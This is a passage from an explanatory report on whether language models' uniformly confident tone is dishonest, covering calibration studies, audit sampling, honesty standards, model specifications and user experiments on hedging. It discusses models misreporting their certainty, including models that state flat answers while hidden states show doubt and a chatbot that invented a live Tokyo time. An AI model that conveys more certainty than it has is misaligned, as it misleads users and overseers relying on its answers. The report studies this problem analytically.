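| Responsiveness b | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following score | 19 | 48 | 76 | 77 |
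| Safety score (toxic content) | 43 | 43 | 58 | 86 |

The base model's confidence followed its accuracy closely, while the tuned model's was almost uniform. An equal blend of the two models recovered about half of the lost responsiveness to accuracy and was slightly more accurate than either one on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Post-training therefore made this model's intrinsic confidence more uniform, which it did not do to the tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested on two sets of trivia. Three question sets are too few for a precise estimate of b.

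Hu and colleagues found similar improvements in calibration with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They tested merging on several kinds of task, but combined the results for MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects.

The equal blend, however, followed instructions much less reliably, and its safety score was no better than the base model's. Even the blend with only 10% of the base model lost about two-thirds of the safety improvement from post-training. Hu and colleagues point out that the base model is already public, so a merged model adds no new danger. But a company whose customers would use the merged model would still have reason to worry.

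### Using confidence to organize human checks

Organizations can also use stated confidence without correcting it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use it only to sort a model's answers into groups, from which people check a random sample. The overall accuracy is then estimated as

θ̂ = Σⱼ πⱼ θ̂ⱼ

where πⱼ is the share of all answers in group j and θ̂ⱼ is the accuracy of the answers checked in that group.

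Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 legal answers, 800 at 95% confidence and 200 at 70%. Reviewers check 80 from the first group and find 60 right (75%), then check 20 from the second and find 8 right (40%). The estimated accuracy across all 1,000 answers is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%. This estimate would be the same if the chatbot had labeled the groups "A" and "B", so the method works even when the confidence figures are wrong.

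Choi and colleagues simulated such audits on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 80.5% of which were right. They used up to five confidence groups and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 checks divided equally among the groups, the typical error in the estimate was 4.6 points. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5 points, because fewer checks went to groups that contained few answers.

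Sorting the answers by confidence helped only modestly. Checking 200 answers at random, without grouping them, would give a typical error of about 2.8 points, and matching the better audit would take about 250 random checks.

Replacing the human reviewers with another language model as judge may not save much human work, because people still have to check enough answers to measure the judge's mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge would have saved human labels, even under ideal conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The questions were multiple-choice with known answers, so the study doesn't cover disagreement between human reviewers.

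If a model states the same confidence in every answer, all the answers fall into one group and the audit becomes an ordinary random sample. The estimate is still valid, but the confidence figures no longer make it more precise. An auditor can group the answers by domain instead, since the formula works for any groups chosen before the checking starts. For the model that is right 88% of the time in science and 55% in law, 100 checks in each domain would give accuracy estimates with standard errors of about three percentage points in science and five in law.

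## Whether uniform confidence is a failure of honesty

Developers can correct a model's confidence without knowing why it was wrong, but whether the model was being dishonest affects what they should do next. They can train a model to report a signal of doubt that it has been leaving out of its answers. If the model has no such signal, training it to sound less sure may only teach it to imitate doubt.

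The answer also depends on what honesty requires. The flat statement "Article 26 governs cross-border transfers" can pass one standard and fail another.

### Lying

To lie is, roughly, to assert something one believes to be false. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that a liar must know or believe the truth to conceal it. By this standard, the wrong article number is probably not a lie about Saudi law, because a model that has misremembered the number does not also believe that the answer is Article 29.

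But a flat statement also conveys something about the speaker. DeVilling draws on J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which separates the words people utter from what they do by uttering them. To assert something is to present oneself as in a position to know it. A model that would name a different article in six out of ten fresh samples isn't in that position, so its flat statement misrepresents its certainty even if it has no better answer to give, and any dishonesty concerns that certainty rather than the law.

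Even stated confidence is not a clear case of dishonesty, because "I am 95% sure" can either describe the model's internal state or predict how often such answers turn out right. The description is false if the model's intrinsic confidence is 40%, but the prediction can be badly wrong even when the model has concealed nothing.

Applying this standard to a language model also requires something that counts as belief. DeVilling holds that models have no beliefs or intentions and judges their output by how it functions for users. Intrinsic confidence is the most practical substitute for belief. Intention is harder to replace, because penalizing hedging can produce unqualified statements even if neither the raters nor the developers wanted to mislead anyone. The closest thing to a lie so far probably comes from the models that learned to answer "it follows" to logic puzzles while a probe could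 still recover the true answer from their hidden states.

In a more everyday case that DeVilling describes, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no live data, it agreed and apologized. The model may already have had this information when it answered, or it may simply have accepted the user's correction. Asking the same model in a new conversation whether it can see a clock would be a better test of whether it had the information.

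### Indifference to truth

Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter cares only about the impression the words make. DeVilling adapts the idea to machines by calling an assertion bullshit if its force depends on how well an audience receives it "rather than evidential warrant". This definition doesn't require the speaker to have a mind, and DeVilling speaks of "bullshit without bullshitter".

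The argument is that human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which shows whether an answer is true, so using their preferences trains a model to seem reliable. DeVilling lists "Uniform confidence; hedging penalized" as the machine counterpart of a person speaking in a sincere tone without justification. If evidence had no effect on how confident a model sounded, the model would sound equally confident about the Coriolis effect and the Saudi statute.

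Frankfurt's description goes too far when applied to what models say, because raters reject the mistakes they can see and RLVR rewards only correctness. In its basic form, though, RLVR ignores whether confidence fits the evidence. The description therefore fits the tone of an answer better than its content, and it fits mathematics less well than subjects where raters can't check the answer. DeVilling's paper is conceptual and offers no new data on either point.

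Indifference is also compatible with both main explanations of uniform confidence. A reward that doesn't depend on evidence could leave a model with an internal signal that it doesn't express, or with no useful signal. Calling the result bullshit criticizes the training, and DeVilling accepts this, describing the problem as "structural, not moral".

### Confidence that fits the evidence

Calibration norms require expressed confidence to fit the evidence, whatever the speaker believes or wants. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should be a primary target for evaluation and training, and it treats a wide range of faults as miscalibration. For example, GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. Hardly anyone would call this fault dishonest, so poor calibration alone can't establish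 dishonesty.

Good calibration can't establish honesty if it exists only in the model's internal probabilities. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% internal confidence and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so users who trust its answers will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling compares this to a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and tells the patient "You definitely have X". Being right about 60% of such patients doesn't excuse the doctor, who still claimed to be certain to each of them without being so. On this view, honesty requires speakers to convey how confident they are in each answer, even if they are well calibrated on average.

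DeVilling says of the trivia model that "the language deceives", although the paper's main claim is that the fault is not deception. The two statements are consistent only if the first is about the effect on readers and the second is about motive.

To measure the fault, DeVilling proposes a ratio:

Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

Φ is the expected assertiveness of the output divided by the expected evidential support for it. A value near 1 is proportionate, and a value far above 1 indicates overreach. DeVilling concedes that evidential support remains difficult to measure. If accuracy is used as a proxy, a model that states everything without hedging, with an assertiveness of 1, has a Φ of about 1.1 in a domain where it is right 90% of the time and 2 where it is right 50% of the time.

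But the ratio has the same weakness as pooled calibration error. A model with an assertiveness of 0.7 everywhere would have a Φ of 1 when both domains are combined, so anyone using the ratio has to calculate it separately for each domain.

Yona and colleagues call matching words to internal confidence "a form of honesty". For them, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. An unhedged answer such as "Article 26" is then honest if the model gives it in nearly every sample, although a calibration norm would still count it as a failure if such answers are often wrong.

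### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists the third value as "Be honest and transparent". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

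Read literally, that summary requires a model only to report the doubt it has, so a model that was almost certain of "Article 26" could state it flatly and comply. The previous version supports a broader duty. In it, OpenAI (2025) listed "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. Reducing the impact of errors is a reason to express uncertainty even when a model has no sense of its own weakness, since a wrong article number does the same damage whether or not the model had doubts about it.

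These are aims rather than descriptions of how models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic has a comparable document, its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. The most relevant virtue here is intellectual humility, which DeVilling, following the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, takes to mean being aware of one's limitations and suitably modest in expressing one's beliefs. A model could lack this awareness, or have it and still write immodestly, and a rule about wording can correct only the writing.

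### Comparing expression with the internal signal

The standards give different verdicts partly because uniform speech can accompany two different internal states. The table sets out the possibilities.

| | Intrinsic confidence varies between domains | Intrinsic confidence is uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence varies | Faithful reporting, if the two vary together | Variation with no internal basis |
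| Expressed confidence is uniform | Misreporting | Ignorance |

Suppose a model answers one question with "the Coriolis effect" in 98% of fresh samples, and a question about Saudi law with "Article 26" in only 40%. If it states both answers without hedging, it misreports its uncertainty. But if it also gives "Article 26" in 98% of samples, the same wording accurately describes its internal state, and the problem is that its confidence doesn't reflect its weakness in Saudi law.

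A model could also hedge more in law than in science even if its internal confidence is the same in both, perhaps because human writers do. Training can accidentally produce hedging that doesn't match the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues point out that the examples developers use to teach hedging are fixed, while the model's knowledge keeps changing. If an example trains a model to write "I don't know" about a fact it knows, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have.

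Users can observe a model's tone and, if they check, its accuracy. A model that misreports its confidence looks the same on both as one that doesn't know it is unreliable. Even many wrong article numbers, stated confidently, therefore aren't enough to establish that a chatbot is dishonest. To show dishonesty, one would also have to measure the model's intrinsic confidence.

Most models fall somewhere between the extremes, and the responsiveness measure b can show roughly where. Let b_E be how far expressed confidence follows accuracy from domain to domain, and b_I how far intrinsic confidence does. The shortfall in expressed confidence then splits into two parts:

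1 − b_E = (1 − b_I) + (b_I − b_E)

The first part is ignorance, which is variation in accuracy that isn't reflected in the model's internal signal. The second is misreporting, which is variation in that signal that isn't reflected in the model's wording.

From legal reasoning to the expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy fell by 70 points, its intrinsic confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and its decisiveness rose from 0.67 to 0.68. Dividing the changes in confidence and decisiveness by the change in accuracy gives rough estimates of 0.14 for b_I and −0.01 for b_E. Ignorance accounts for 0.86 of the total shortfall of 1.01, and misreporting for about 0.16, allowing for rounding. These estimates cover only one small model on two question sets, and the wording came from its written reasoning, not its final answers.

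Whether an error looks like ignorance or misreporting also depends on which internal measure one uses. The tuned Mistral-7B's near-certain errors look like ignorance when judged by token probability, but a probe could partly separate them from near-certain right answers, which suggests misreporting. It isn't obvious that the probe reveals what the model "believes". A polygraph might pick up signs of doubt that a witness isn't aware of, and the witness wouldn't be lying by leaving them out. The case for misreporting is stronger if the signal already affects the model's other behavior, such as whether it looks up a fact or declines to answer when errors have serious consequences.

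Training can also cause ignorance. The uniformly confident wording of the tuned version of Gemma 3 12B may accurately reflect its internal state, but only because post-training had already made that state uniform.

### A duty to hedge without feeling doubt

One reply is that ignorance is no excuse for a speaker who knows that its record is uneven. People who know they often mix up dates should say so when they give one, however clear the memory seems. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, which DeVilling cites, speakers should say only what they believe to be true and have adequate evidence for. Somebody who sincerely states a date from a memory they know to be poor meets the first requirement but not the second, so they are negligent rather than lying.

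Models may not know how accurate they are in each subject. Their training data presumably includes reports that chatbots invent legal citations, but such general warnings don't seem to give them usable figures, since most models estimate their own accuracy by subject poorly. If the prompt includes those figures, however, models can repeat them without error.

Suppose a company's instructions to a model include its accuracy figures, which are 88% on science questions and 55% on legal questions. The model now has different information about the two domains, even if it would still name Article 26 in 98% of samples. If it still sounds equally sure in both, it is withholding relevant information that it could easily report. The argument from duty therefore shows that ignorance stops being a defense once the model has the figures, but not that the earlier ignorance was dishonest.

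This duty also calls for specific hedges, such as "I often get article numbers wrong in the laws of smaller countries." Ending every answer with "I could be wrong" doesn't satisfy it, because the speaker knows more than that.

Even if a model has no record of its accuracy in each subject, its developer often does, so the model's lack of a record doesn't settle whether the developer has been candid. A developer that has tested its model subject by subject may know that the model gets most legal questions wrong. If it still releases the model with the same assured tone in law as in biology, honesty might require it to publish the figures or put them in the model's instructions.

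### Training models to confess

If models were hiding errors they knew about, training them to confess should reveal some of those errors. In the 2025 confession study mentioned earlier, Joglekar and colleagues found that this training worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations.

Yona and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of ignorance, because rewarding candor cannot get a model to admit that an article number is false if nothing inside the model represents the number as false.

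This interpretation is reasonable, but the result supports it less strongly than it first appears to. A rule violation may be visible in the text the model has just produced, but the text alone doesn't show whether "Article 26" is correct. Training may also fail to transfer because the two tasks require different skills. Confidence training has failed to transfer between reasoning and retrieval tasks even where models had a usable signal.

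Asking a model to confess its mistakes is also a crude way to detect doubt. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers and 30 of them are wrong. If someone asks whether each answer is a mistake, the honest reply is "probably not" every time. The model would confess to none of its 30 errors without concealing anything. Its uncertainty would be obvious if it stated its confidence as a number.

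So the failure is evidence against the idea that models secretly know which of their factual claims are false. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that models have doubts they don't express, which is the kind of misreporting most relevant to uniform confidence.

### How readers take a confident tone

A flat tone misleads people only if they take it as a sign of reliability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 US participants and answers from three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from ten MMLU subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and estimated the probability that it was right.

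In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table compares how well these participants' estimates and the models' intrinsic confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
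| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had a useful signal, but very little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models had doubt to express. In terms of the two-by-two table, the explanations look much more like misreporting than ignorance, although the study compared individual answers, not domains.

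Readers who knew more about a subject didn't seem to judge answers about it any better. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% with those who rated it lower. For GPT-3.5's answers, the AUROC was 0.600 for the more confident group and 0.579 for the other, a difference that could easily be chance, and their calibration errors were almost identical. These were self-ratings by members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about practising lawyers or doctors. But it gives no reason to think that ordinary users can make up for a uniform tone by knowing which subjects are hard.

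In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers' trust rose as the opening changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". It also rose with length, though longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence giving only the answer and the model's confidence.

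Steyvers and colleagues assigned these phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence, so across the experiment the hedges carried almost no information, but readers believed them anyway. People evidently take a model's statements about its own certainty at face value, which makes misleading ones more harmful.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across both experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

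This limits what honest wording can do by itself, because a reader who learns that "Article 26" is doubtful still doesn't know that the answer is Article 29. But the participants had to rely on the model and their own knowledge. Outside an experiment, a reader who saw a hedge would naturally check the statute.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes for the confident explanations. One is that raters preferred convincing answers during training. The other is that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces text that makes the answer look likely, much as people convince themselves of a choice they have already made. If the second is right, some misreporting would remain even if raters didn't dislike hedges.

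### Whether users want hedges

A developer might defend the assured tone by saying that users like it. Constant hedging slows people down and can look like incompetence, particularly in quick work such as programming, and raters tend to mark hedged answers down. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag one date or one line of code as uncertain and state the rest plainly. They also exclude creative writing, where nobody needs a warning that the content is invented.

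A chatbot can indeed hedge a single answer briefly. It could explain what Saudi law requires for transfers abroad and add "I'm not certain of the article number", so that with seven more words the reader knows exactly what to check. Yona and colleagues also want hedges to identify the source of the doubt, because a reader should respond differently to "It depends on what you meant" than to "I do not recall".

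How many correct answers a language model would have to hedge depends on how well it can detect its errors. Suppose 25 of 100 factual answers are wrong. Under the same bell-curve model used for refusals, a language model with an AUROC of 0.71 would have to hedge 59 answers to catch 20 of the errors, and 39 of those 59 would be right. Catching ten errors would take about 21 hedges. With an AUROC of 0.85, catching 20 would take about 41. A hedged answer is more useful than a refusal, but hedging 59 of 100 answers is close to the constant hedging that users are said to dislike.

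Local hedging therefore works best against misreporting, where the model has a signal for which claims to flag. A model that is equally sure of everything it writes about Saudi law cannot single out the article number. Its developer would have to choose between a warning on the whole subject and no warning.

The evidence on what users prefer is also less clear than the objection implies. People who favor a decisive answer usually don't know whether it is right, and they might choose differently if they did. Human judges strongly preferred hedged answers produced with MetaFaith to answers produced by simply asking the model to express uncertainty, but the comparison didn't include unhedged answers.

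Even if users clearly preferred decisive answers, that wouldn't settle the question of honesty. KIberblick reports that the new Model Spec drops most of its detailed guidance on style and leaves style more to users' preferences. A user's taste for flat answers should prevail if hedging is a matter of style, but not if it is part of being truthful about uncertainty. A patient's wish for good news, similarly, doesn't entitle a doctor to invent a diagnosis. A user who explicitly asks for answers without hedges is a different case, because that user knows the doubts are missing and won't take a flat answer as a sign of certainty.
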